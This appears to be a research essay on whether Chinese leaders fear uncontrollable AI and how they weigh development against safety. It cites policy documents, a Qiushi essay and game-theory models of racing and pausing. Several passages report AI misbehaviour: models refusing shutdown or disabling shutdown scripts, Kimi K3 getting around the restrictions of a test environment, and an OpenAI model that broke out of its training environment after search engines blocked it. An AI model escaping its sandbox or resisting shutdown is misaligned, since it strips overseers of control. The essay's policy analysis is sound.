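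Parts of version 3.0 only repeat Xi. Its principle on preventing loss of control copies his Shanghai sentence about laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, so that sentence isn't new evidence. But Xi also seems to have adopted wording from regulators. According to Wen, the 2024 version dealt with "inherent" risks and the 2025 version with "secondary" ones, so regulators were using both terms before Xi did in July 2026.

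The framework also helps show what that pair of terms might cover. Version 3.0 classes models that refuse to shut down as an inherent risk and AI's escape from human control as a secondary one. This gives some support to Arcesati's suggestion that Xi was thinking of flaws in how developers build models. But the inherent risks also include made-up answers, biased data and foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips. Xi may have had any of these in mind, or may simply have wanted a phrase that covers everything.

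The technical detail that the drafters add to Xi's words is good evidence that they believe the risk is real, but weaker evidence that Xi does. The framework is also limited as planning, because it isn't binding law. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies, and says that firms that follow it will also earn more trust from customers. Issuing guidance is some planning, but having resources ready for an emergency would be more reassuring.

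### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* outranks a standards committee, but it is hard to say how much of its authority the November 2026 essay carries. Qing Yuan's sentence on human survival ends a long paragraph about cross-border risks. The paragraph first lists forged recordings of politicians and doctored historical footage, then automated attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities, and then autonomous weapons whose errors could escalate a conflict within moments.

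Qing Yuan calls the danger to human survival "even more alarming" than these, and traces it to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster and might develop goals that differ from what humans expect. This is loss of control as Western safety researchers describe it. Neither Xi nor Ding has publicly said anything so specific.

Most of the essay is about other problems. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan complains that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay contrasts American and European ideas of individual rights with the developing world's concern for fair development. Qing Yuan also argues that international rule-making is slow, fragmented and badly enforced, and that "individual countries" make this worse with export controls and exclusive clubs.

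The remedies closely follow these complaints. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools that detect deepfakes and trace software flaws, and wants rich countries to help poor ones with computing power and training. The essay argues that no country should force a single model of regulation on others, but that there should be safety red lines nobody may cross. To address the danger of runaway AI, it cites Xi's July sentence about monitoring, warning, emergency response and human control. It does not specify what a red line might forbid or who would stop a model that crossed one.

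Qing Yuan also advises governments to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday services, because rivalry makes a full agreement unlikely in the short term. Success with these is supposed to build trust for harder subjects. This may be sound diplomacy, but it is a slow response to a danger that Qing Yuan finds more alarming than attacks on power grids, and it raises doubt about how worried Qing Yuan is.

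One reasonable answer is that the author may think nothing more ambitious is possible yet, since the essay also says that distrust has blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reported in November. His judgement of the outlet seems fair. *Qiushi* printed the essay in its regular issue, under the heading "Focus on AI", so its editors must have thought the sentence acceptable to their superiors. Publication doesn't show whether a superior asked for it. If "Qing Yuan" is a writing group with instructions from the leadership, the sentence would be important evidence about what the leadership thinks. If Qing Yuan is a scholar or a staff writer, the essay mainly shows what a Party author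 is allowed to say.

The ideas in the sentence had also appeared two months earlier in a TC260 technical document, which discussed recursive self-improvement and risks to human survival. The essay put them more bluntly, in *Qiushi*, which Party officials across the country read. It is therefore better evidence that the concern is spreading inside the party-state than that any top leader has changed their mind.

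### Three different fears

Chinese officials are afraid of several things when they talk about the dangers of AI, and these fears recommend quite different actions.

| What leaders might fear | Who or what does the harm | What the fear gives them reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes all human control | The AI, whoever built it | Restrain dangerous models everywhere, including China's own |
| Foreign models attack Chinese infrastructure | Foreign governments and hackers | Strengthen defences and build models that are just as capable |
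| AI weakens Party rule | Critics at home and propagandists abroad | Control what models produce and what people post |

A leader who fears American cyberattacks may want Chinese developers to move faster, while one who fears deepfakes of Xi may be satisfied with any model that produces no political content.

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, gave the clearest account of these other fears on 13 September 2026, in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信). Chen's essay lists six risks and puts political security first. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June. Chen warns that "hostile forces" can use AI to produce rumours and deepfakes cheaply and in bulk, directly threatening the political system and its ideology. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), by the translator David Cowhig, gives the example of networks of automated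 accounts, each with a convincing human voice, that could threaten the Party's governing position.

The next risk in Chen's essay is cyberwarfare. Chen treats Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the start of a new stage, in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and fights other AI. The remaining risks are espionage and leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on the way China governs society, and the changing character of war, which Chen illustrates with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

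In five of the six risks, the harm comes from people, whether propagandists, hackers, spies, foreign governments or enemy armies. The strain on government is a partial exception. There, Chen mentions opaque algorithms and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for automated decisions, but doesn't describe a system that people can't switch off. None of the six risks is a model acting against everyone's wishes, and Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

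That summer's incidents make the omission more striking. By August, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If Chen's main worry were models that get around their restrictions, a Chinese example would have been as useful as an American one, but Chen named American models and described what they could do to China.

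This is decent evidence that loss of control isn't Chen's main concern, but weaker evidence about Xi. Security ministers tend to focus on the enemies their ministries exist to fight, so a danger that Chen leaves out may still worry the rest of the government. The day after Chen's essay appeared, TC260 published its box on models that refuse to shut down, and reading only one of the two documents would give a misleading idea of what China fears.

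The three fears can also overlap. TC260 warns that an agent given a legitimate task might launch a cyberattack to complete it. An American model that escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power station would be both a runaway AI and a foreign attack, and Chinese officials might not know at first which they were facing.

Some people argue that the Party must fear losing control of AI because it wants to control everything. This is partly right, because an AI that escaped all human control would escape the Party's too. But in DigiChina's 2025 forum, Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, rejected the stronger claim that the Party would never allow artificial general intelligence because it couldn't tolerate an uncontrollable superhuman mind. She thought policymakers tacitly favoured the technology, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.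 The Party may also overestimate how much control it has, which would make it less afraid of losing it.

### Officials who think AI is overhyped

People who think AI will never be very capable have little reason to fear losing control of it, and some influential people in China have held roughly this view. The most relevant example in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) is Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, who said that large models were overhyped and still a long way from being real tools of production. At least one senior official at the regulator that oversees the safety framework was therefore unimpressed by the technology at a time when the framework already listed the risk of AI seeking power.

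Other doubters include Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who said people exaggerate isolated successes. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence, called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. Fu describes scepticism about large language models as the consensus and cites a survey in which most experts took a negative view of them. But the survey came out in March 2023, before China had a chatbot of its own, and Fu acknowledges that some of the experts may have changed their minds.

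These doubts weaken the claim that China fears uncontrollable AI, but less than they first appear to. Many of Fu's sceptics are worried about waste. They ask whether AI will really raise growth, or whether every province needs its own AI industry, a question Xi himself asked in July 2025. Someone can oppose building data centres in Guangxi and still believe that a much more advanced model in Beijing might one day resist shutdown. Zhu complains that enthusiasm for large models crowds out basic research, but he runs a programme to build artificial general intelligence, so he presumably thinks it is possible.

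The doubts are also becoming dated. Nearly all of Fu's examples are from 2025 or earlier, and TC260 wrote in September 2026 that models had since made breakthroughs in planning long tasks and complex reasoning. An official who thought chatbots were overrated in early 2025 might easily think differently after reading about models that hack into real companies.

The doubts may still help explain why leaders took so long to mention loss of control. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China thought it could win its competition with the United States by using AI across the economy, and did not see that competition as a race to artificial general intelligence. A government that sees AI mainly as a way to run factories better will worry mainly about factory accidents. If Xi held this view in 2025, his 2026 warning may reflect a recent change of mind, which would be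 easier to reverse than a long-held view.

### Whose fear the record supports

The strongest evidence for the claim that China fears uncontrollable AI comes from the specialists who draft its technical documents. They describe specific ways control could fail and revise them as evidence comes in. Their 2026 text treats the problem as more immediate than their 2024 text did. They probably wouldn't keep doing this year after year if they thought the danger was imaginary. But these specialists don't make the decisions that the claim is about.

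Xi probably thinks that losing control of AI is likely enough to deserve some preparation. He has raised it in a closed meeting as well as in public, and his wording resembles that of specialists who seem worried. Nothing in the public record shows that he considers the danger as great as Qing Yuan describes, or that he thinks about it often.

There is much less evidence about the other leaders who would have to agree to a major decision. Ding's rhino could refer to almost anything. Chen is plainly afraid of what AI might do to China, but the published evidence is about enemies using AI, not about AI that nobody can stop. Other officials have mostly repeated Xi's phrases, which they would do whether or not they believed them.

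A single document from the top leadership could change this assessment. For example, if the next Politburo summary described models that disable their own shutdown scripts, that would be better evidence that China's top leaders fear uncontrollable AI than ten more essays in *Qiushi*.

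## What it means to rank one danger below another goal

Even if the next Politburo summary described models that disable their own shutdown scripts, and it became clear that Xi was afraid of them, outsiders still wouldn't know what he would give up to reduce the danger. Many would say something like "China puts development first", which could mean that China would never spend any money on preventing loss of control, or only that it won't stop training large models while American companies keep training theirs.

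A precise claim about China's priorities states what China would do, what it would give up and under what conditions. For example, someone might claim that Chinese leaders would delay the country's strongest models by three months if American companies did the same, even if Chinese companies lost a tenth of their foreign customers as a result. That claim is specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, unlike "China takes safety seriously".

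### Strict rankings and exchange rates

A strict ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A government that ranked development strictly above safety would pick whichever plan gave it more development, and would consider safety only to break a tie. If one plan made the AI industry grow by 20% a year with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and another made it grow by 19.9% with a 1% chance, the government would choose the first.

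It is hard to believe that any government would refuse to give up even a little advantage in AI for more safety. The engineers who helped draft China's safety framework could have spent those weeks building models, and a government with that strict ranking would have told them to. The opposite ranking, with safety strictly first, is no more plausible. Even airlines, which say that safety comes first, fly planes that would be safer on the ground.

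Real governments have something more like an exchange rate, meaning the amount of development they would give up for a given amount of safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing is a mistake, describes racing as a willingness to sacrifice "some amount of safety" for competitive advantages. Even a government that races may therefore refuse to sacrifice more than that. The exchange rate also depends on which precautions a government has already taken. The first few tend to improve safety without slowing development much, while later ones slow it more and add less safety. Leaders might therefore accept ten precautions and refuse the eleventh without having changed their minds.

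### When a restraint is worth its cost

A simple rule describes how such a government would choose. It accepts a restraint when

*fall in the probability of catastrophe* × *loss if the catastrophe happens* > *cost in advantage*

with all three quantities as the leaders themselves estimate them.

Fear concerns the probability of the catastrophe and the size of the loss. The choice also depends on how far restraint would lower that probability and what the government would have to give up. Fear limits how much a government should give up, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. A government that sees a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units should never give up more than 50 to prevent it. But any available measure may be worth far less than that limit, as quitting is to a smoker who doubts that stopping now would help.

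Economists already use similar reasoning to decide how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the size of the risk and the value of the lives at stake. With cautious American figures, a 1% rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its size, the risk of extinction is 1%, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. The product suggests spending about 1.8% of national income. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% a year, but if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. The model includes no rival who could overtake the people spending on safety, so it leaves out the loss that governments in a race worry about most.

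The rule also explains how leaders could be extremely afraid and still not slow down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe ruins both players, whoever causes it. A player who waits faces the same ruin as one who deploys, so the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between them, however bad it is. In terms of the rule, waiting doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe, so it doesn't reduce the expected loss.

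This result depends on the strong assumption that waiting achieves nothing. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Their players decide before the race begins, whereas Tan's take the rival's acceleration as given. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether restraint can still change anything, and players could fear misaligned AI equally in both.

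### Three cases with invented numbers

Suppose a government believes that a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI would do it 1,000 units of harm, and that there is a 10% chance of one in the next twenty years. It considers three measures. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Value of that fall | Cost in advantage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | Refuse |
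| Slowing down together with the rival | 3 | 30 | 5 | Accept |
| A cheap precaution, such as an emergency phone line | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Accept |

In this example, a country that slows down alone does little for safety, because its rival's models remain as dangerous as before. It also loses customers and the military lead to the rival. If both countries slow down, both sources of danger shrink and neither country gains on the other, though cures and profits still arrive later.

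The government has the same fear and the same values in the first two rows. An observer might still conclude that it cared more about development than survival after seeing it refuse to slow down alone, or the opposite after seeing it sign an agreement.

A government that is barely worried might put the whole risk at 0.4%. If it thinks the phone line would remove a quarter of that risk, it accepts the line, because the benefit is 1 and the loss is 0.5. But it would refuse to slow down together with its rival even if that removed the entire risk, because the benefit would be only 4 and the loss would be 5.

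### Slowing down alone or together

Published models find a similar difference between unilateral and reciprocal restraint. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example, also with illustrative numbers, in which the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race, 20% if one does and 10% if neither does. Each country gets 1.0 if both race, 2.5 if both pause, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other races. So pausing alone halves the risk and is still a mistake, because the rival ends up with all the strategic control. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from a joint pause, 0.9 comes from the lower risk and 0.6 from money it no longer spends on development. (Each would do better still by cheating in secret, which is a problem for the design of agreements.)

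In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a state must think loss of control is before it will pause. They measure this in multiples of the value of winning the race safely, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give a threshold of about 1.6 if the rival pauses and 8.9 if it races. A state that considered loss of control 4 times as bad as winning safely is good would therefore pause only if its rival did. Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a state between them would still base its choice on its rival's.

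A trailing state must fear the danger more than the leading state does before it makes the same decision. If its rival would win 73% of races run with equal caution, its thresholds rise to about 2.8 and 13.4. American AI models still lead, so by this calculation Chinese leaders would have to be more frightened than American leaders before they agreed to the same pause.

Other results cast doubt on the invented figure of 0.2 points for slowing down alone. In Gan's simulation, the risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leading country pauses alone for a year and 27% if both pause, so a unilateral pause reduces the risk almost as much as a joint one. But the country that pauses in the simulation is ahead, and its follower needs a year to catch up. China would be the follower, so pausing alone would not slow the leader.

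The simulation also assumes that once one country finishes safely, the danger from the other ends. A two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 7% with that assumption and 79% without it. Two leaders with the same fear could therefore disagree about whether a pause was worth having, depending on whether they accept the assumption.

How much Chinese leaders think they would achieve by slowing down unilaterally probably depends on whose models worry them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, suggests that the Party expects an uncontrollable model to come from a rushing American company and believes it has its own companies under control. If so, Chinese leaders would see almost no use in slowing down on their own, however much they feared American models. More incidents like the Chinese model Kimi K3's escape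 from its test restrictions might change that view.

American officials reason much the same way. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark rules out pausing alone but leaves open what he would do if China agreed to pause.

Reciprocal restraint also requires some confidence that the rival is slowing down. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. As in Kydd's model of trust, cooperating is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. In the invented cases, the government gains 25 (30 minus 5) if the rival keeps its word. If the rival cheats, the government has in effect slowed down alone and loses 18. It should therefore accept only if it thinks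 the rival is more than about 42% likely to comply. At 30% it should refuse, even though it fears the danger just as much.

Expectations matter in a similar way in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms race when the hazard is low and hold back when it is high. In between, the same risk and profits can sustain either a race or a slowdown, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

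### Position relative to a rival

A country that slows its AI development suffers an absolute loss, because it waits longer for better medicines, factories and weapons. It may also lose position, depending on what its rival gains in the meantime. An agreement that slows both countries equally still causes the absolute loss, and it avoids a loss of position only if neither country expected the gap between them to change.

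Suppose Chinese leaders expected to overtake the United States within three years, and valued this at 40 units. Under an agreement that froze the gap, they would then lose 45 units instead of 5, so they would refuse a deal worth 30. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If Chinese leaders instead expected to fall further behind, a freeze would improve their position.

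Chinese objections to American proposals are mostly about competitive position. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* article, Qi (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma also predicts that no company will really slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made this reading easy by combining his call to slow down with one for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Under both measures, China would fall further behind as well as slow down.

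In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Su says Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". This is good evidence that such a pause would require China to give up more than it is willing to, but it doesn't show how China would respond to one it had helped design.

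In August, the state broadcaster CCTV posted two conditions for talks with Washington. The two countries should distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress says that observers widely took the post as a signal of China's terms. The post is weak evidence of what Xi would sign, but it is more specific than the phrase "development first", which contains no conditions.

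*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal) notes the realist claim that states often fail to cooperate because they fear a rival will gain more. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* accepts this for two competitors but finds that the fear matters much less when there are more. That bodes badly for cooperation on AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest. Powell (1991) attributes a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces rather than a fixed desire to win. On that account, Chinese leaders might care less about a gap with the United States if they had less reason to fear how Washington would use it.

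China's record suggests that its priorities change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 China's AI policy has cycled between favoring control and favoring growth, as China's view of its technology and economy relative to others has changed. Much of that "control" is political control over what AI produces, so this isn't direct evidence of how China weighs the risk of losing control of AI. But it does make it unlikely that China permanently ranks growth above everything else.

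### Survival and distant dangers

Giving human survival a finite value, such as 1,000 units, is consistent with how governments behave. Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Leaders who thought extinction was infinitely bad would have to ban advanced AI outright to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of it.

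A more serious difficulty is that leaders may see both runaway AI and falling behind a rival as threats to the Party's survival. The Center for American Progress points out that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. Leaders may fear that a much stronger United States could do the same. Suppose that if China slowed down alone, a runaway AI would be 0.2 percentage points less likely to end Party rule, but a foreign rival would be one percentage point more likely to end it. A leader who cared only about the Party's survival would refuse to slow down. The rule still works in this case, provided that it counts the added danger from the rival as part of what China gives up by slowing down.

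If leaders had a threshold for risk, their choices in calm years would be a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis. They might tolerate any risk that seems to be below 1%, say, and find anything above it intolerable. They would then give up almost nothing to reduce the risk for years, but almost anything after a frightening incident. Nobody outside the leadership would know where the threshold was.

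Leaders may also care less about a catastrophe if it is far in the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that for someone who discounts the future, faster growth now can outweigh extinction later, even if extinction is certain. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, a loss of 1,000 units in thirty years counts as only 57 today. Slowing down together with the rival would then be worth less than 2, so they would refuse to give up 5 for it. At 3% a year, it would be worth about 12, and they would accept.

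Discounting matters much less if the danger is close. Even at 10% a year, a catastrophe five years away would count as about 620 units, and the joint slowdown would be worth almost 19. Officials who believe their own regulators' warning that AI is already speeding up its own development have less excuse for leaving the danger to someone else.

### A state is not one chooser

The rule treats China as one person with one set of estimates. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model does this too, and that countless "nested games" go on inside each country. For example, a ruling party that faces an election in two years may choose differently from a country that plans for thirty. China has no such elections, but its provincial governments want data centres and its companies want customers.

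These interests can conflict even when an agreement benefits the country as a whole. In the invented case, slowing down together brings China a net gain of 25 units, but its AI companies might bear most of the loss of 5 while the gain of 30 is spread over everyone in the country. The companies would then have good reason to lobby against the agreement, and to cheat once Beijing had signed it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi, and that Beijing's bureaucrats don't fully control the companies.

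Competition can even produce a race that nobody wants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The fact that many Chinese companies are training ever larger models is therefore weak evidence that Xi or even the companies' own managers think the race is worth its risks.

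This objection limits what the rule can explain, but doesn't make it useless. The rule fits choices made by a few leaders, such as whether to sign a treaty, fairly well, but fits the thousands of later choices by inspectors, local officials and engineers much less well. Leaders who expect trouble with enforcement should count it as a drawback and expect to gain less safety.

The claim that "development ranks higher" is therefore incomplete without the size of the loss a leader would accept and the conditions for accepting it. A leader might refuse to slow down alone if it meant losing 20 units, agree to slow down with the United States if it meant losing 5, and refuse again if the agreement made second place permanent. A leader could sincerely believe the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity and still agree to the joint slowdown with a loss of 5, because the slogan doesn't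 specify the size of the loss or a rival's behaviour.

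## The slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity

The Chinese slogan is 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest lack of *anquan*". Its known users are a scientist and, less certainly, a businessman. No text has turned up in which Xi or the Politburo uses it, and without one nobody should attribute it to them. Because it sounds like settled Party policy, a foreign reader could easily take it as proof that Beijing would never slow down.

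### Who has used it

The clearest use of the slogan is in the headline of an interview with Gong Ke, a scientist and educator: *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026) ("Gong Ke: AI development must be unified with safety, and it is not developing that is the greatest insecurity"). The Chinese news organisation Caixin published the interview on 28 October.

The headline adds the character 才, translated as "it is ... that" in the English. Chinese speakers often use it to correct someone who has misidentified the problem. Caixin began the article with a 13 October letter in which about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to coordinate safety standards and incident reports for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. As Caixin describes it, the scientists didn't ask anyone to stop developing AI, so the headline responds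 to a more extreme demand than theirs.

Caixin's summary of Gong's views is milder than the headline. Gong thinks demands for absolute safety shouldn't bring development to a halt. He favours "agile governance", which usually means rules that officials can adjust quickly as the technology changes, and wants engineers to build ethical norms into their designs and monitor models throughout their life cycle. The slogan doesn't appear in this summary, so an editor may have made Gong's wording stronger.

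The businessman is Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360 and a member of China's main political advisory body. Insider Monkey, an investment website, reports that Zhou called falling behind the biggest security risk in AI. This is much the same idea as the slogan, but the site doesn't give a date or Zhou's original Chinese, so the report is poor evidence that the slogan is older than Gong's interview.

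### From Deng to Xi

The slogan has a famous precursor in 发展才是硬道理, "development is the fixed principle" (literally, the "hard truth"). Deng Xiaoping, who had begun China's market reforms, rallied the Party around that phrase on a tour of southern China in 1992. Both phrases contain 才, and many Chinese readers would probably recognize the similarity in Caixin's headline. Deng's successor, Jiang Zemin, wrote Deng's phrase into official doctrine in 1997. For three decades the whole party-state revolved around economic growth, according to *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*, an annotated translation from the Center for Strategic Translation, a US group that studies Party texts.

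Xi raised the standing of security. In 2014 he introduced the formula of coordinating development and security, which the Center translates as "integrating" them. He also began to say that development is the foundation of security and security the prerequisite for development. But for several years the new phrases appeared only in security documents, and the economic planners who wrote the 2016 five-year plan kept the older language of development as the "first priority" (第一要务). The formula didn't get its own section in a five-year plan until 2021. The older phrase never quite disappeared, and TC260, the standards committee, applied it to AI innovation in its September 2026 framework.

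Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, explained the change in the *People's Daily* in December 2020. He called development the Party's top priority but also insisted that "one cannot be prioritized at the expense of the other". He reconciled these claims by comparing development and security to the wheels of a cart or the wings of a bird. The Center for Strategic Translation finds this rather self-serving, because in practice it gave security officials like Chen more influence over economic planning.

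In early 2022 the Party's propaganda department and the office of its National Security Commission sent a manual to Party committees across China. They told officials that development and better living standards "are not everything", in a chapter that the Center for Strategic Translation introduces in *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*. This was a change for officials whose careers had depended on local growth figures.

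By the autumn of 2026, writers in official outlets routinely gave development and security equal rank. Jin Xuan, in a *People's Daily* article that *Qiushi*'s website reposted on 30 September, called coordinating the two an important principle for the five-year plan that had just begun. The same month, the commentator Qiu Xia extended Deng's phrase that development is the hard truth, adding that security is also the hard truth. In November, a theory article in the *Economic Daily* described both as great matters on which a country's rise or fall depends.

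The slogan about not developing is therefore closer to Deng's language than to Xi's, except for the word "security", which is Xi's favourite. Once Xi had made security so important, anyone who wanted to defend development had good reason to describe it as a kind of security.

Someone who uses the slogan could mean at least four things:

- Development matters more than safety.
- Development makes China safer.
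- China shouldn't stop developing AI altogether.
- Officials shouldn't regulate AI too heavily.

### Development above safety

The slogan's wording doesn't fit well with ranking development above safety. A doctor who tells a patient that not eating is the greatest threat to health isn't ranking food above health. Likewise, someone who calls not developing the greatest insecurity treats development as a way to protect *anquan*. Caixin's headline also begins with a call to unify development and safety. If the speaker did mean a strict ranking, the priority claim would be false for any significant sacrifice, but neither Gong's summary nor the official formula supports that reading.

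A more plausible reading is that the speaker may think falling behind the United States is worse than the risk of losing control of AI. A leader who believed this would probably refuse to restrain AI development alone but could still agree to do so if the United States did the same.

The double meaning of *anquan* makes it hard to know which dangers a speaker is comparing, since 不安全 can mean either "unsafe" or "insecure". If a journalist asks whether a powerful model might escape from its developers, the slogan is an odd answer, because the question is about an accident that not building the model would prevent. The slogan would be a sensible answer if the question were how China would cope with losing its supply of foreign chips. A speaker can therefore take a question about accidents and reply about national weakness without changing the word, and perhaps without noticing.

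Chinese officials do worry about national weakness. The 2022 manual calls innovation a matter of survival, and describes "strangleholds", the points where foreigners could cut off technology that Chinese firms need, as the economy's Achilles' heel. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 Politburo session thought the leadership likely saw falling behind on AI as an existential threat. In Jin Xuan's long article on the official formula, most of the *anquan* concerns grain, energy, supply chains and housing. Jin asks for better AI laws and ethical rules in part of one sentence, and never mentions loss of control.

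But Chinese writers also use the word for accidents. One example is *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), by Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng asks readers to imagine AI's equivalent of the Chernobyl accident and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems. The Chernobyl example conflicts with a literal reading of the slogan, because the Soviet Union had developed nuclear power and the danger came from one of its own reactors. The article shows that someone at the Party School can publish an argument that starts from the possibility of catastrophe, though a doctoral student's work doesn't establish the school's position.

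### Development as a means to safety

The slogan can also mean that developing AI helps a country protect itself, as Xi's line about development being the foundation of security suggests. There is some truth in this. A country with capable models can use them to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. It also has engineers who understand the models well enough to test them. He Tao (何涛), an editor at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, asked governments in September 2026 to support the use of AI to guard against the risks of AI.

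Some Chinese researchers reverse the argument. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) argues that controlling AI's risks is meant to keep its development steady and healthy, not to hinder it. The two arguments are compatible, and many officials probably believe both. But they don't help much when development and safety conflict. A company with a thousand chips free for a month can use them to train a larger model or to look for dangerous behaviour in its current one, and it still has to choose even if it believes that each goal serves the other.

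Someone who really valued AI development because it made people safer would want to stop once it no longer did. They might accept strict limits on models that improve themselves but refuse any on tools that repair software. The priority claim could then be true of the most dangerous systems but not of most others. Someone who had already decided to build everything would always find some safety reason for the next model.

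It is hard to tell these two people apart from what they write. The 2022 manual raises the same problem, because it presents almost every existing economic policy as a matter of security. It defends measures against inequality, for example, as protection against populism and political polarisation. The editors at the Center for Strategic Translation can't tell whether security was the real reason for these policies or a justification added afterwards.

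### Refusing to stop

The third meaning fits Gong's summary best, because there he rejects standing still in pursuit of absolute safety. Few people in this debate demand either. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* ("Experts discuss getting AI to do good"; Zhao Jiahong, Liu Yuan and Kong Renyuan, 2026) reports that several scholars at a Beijing forum in July agreed that absolute safety is hard to achieve and the aim is to reduce risk as far as possible. One of the speakers was Zeng Yi, who has signed a call to pause large AI experiments. So someone can accept Gong's premise and still want to slow down.

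Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, a region on the border with Vietnam, said something similar to AI ministers from China and South-East Asia in Nanning on 17 September 2026. Chen said that risk was no reason to give up developing AI, and that people must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. The ministers included the first of these statements in their five points of agreement, as Meng Yaxu (孟亚旭, 2026) reported for Phoenix, a Chinese news site.

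Chen's remark is more useful than the slogan because it allows for slowing down at times, as does Xi's image of a thousand-li horse that has to run both fast and steadily. But Chen didn't say what would make him slow down, or by how much. The problems he listed were deepfakes, leaks of private data and biased algorithms, none of which would require a halt to training larger models.

Guangxi plans to bring in AI developed in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, adapt it locally, and use it in South-East Asia. If the central government put a brake on the most advanced models, most of the immediate loss would fall on companies elsewhere, while Guangxi could go on adapting the models it already had. Chen's willingness to mention a brake is therefore weak evidence that he would give up much to use it.

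Developers can slow AI development without stopping it completely. Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026), writing in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, described two American examples in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("Loss-of-control incidents are frequent: does AI need to slow down?"). On 20 September, an OpenAI model told to find the author of a blog post got no results from its search tool. It tried Google and Bing, which blocked it, then found a hole in its closed training environment and connected to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 12 minutes, and staff ended that training run within hours. The company also paused training of its newest model, its second such pause in three months. Anthropic had also paused some of its training for several weeks that month.

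Nobody would say that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped developing AI. A Chinese official could likewise approve a pause of the same length and keep repeating the slogan without contradiction. On this reading, the slogan rules out only an indefinite ban, and the priority claim could still be true for testing delays, limits on particular abilities, or even a joint slowdown of a year or two. But this reading isn't evidence that Chinese leaders would accept any of these measures.

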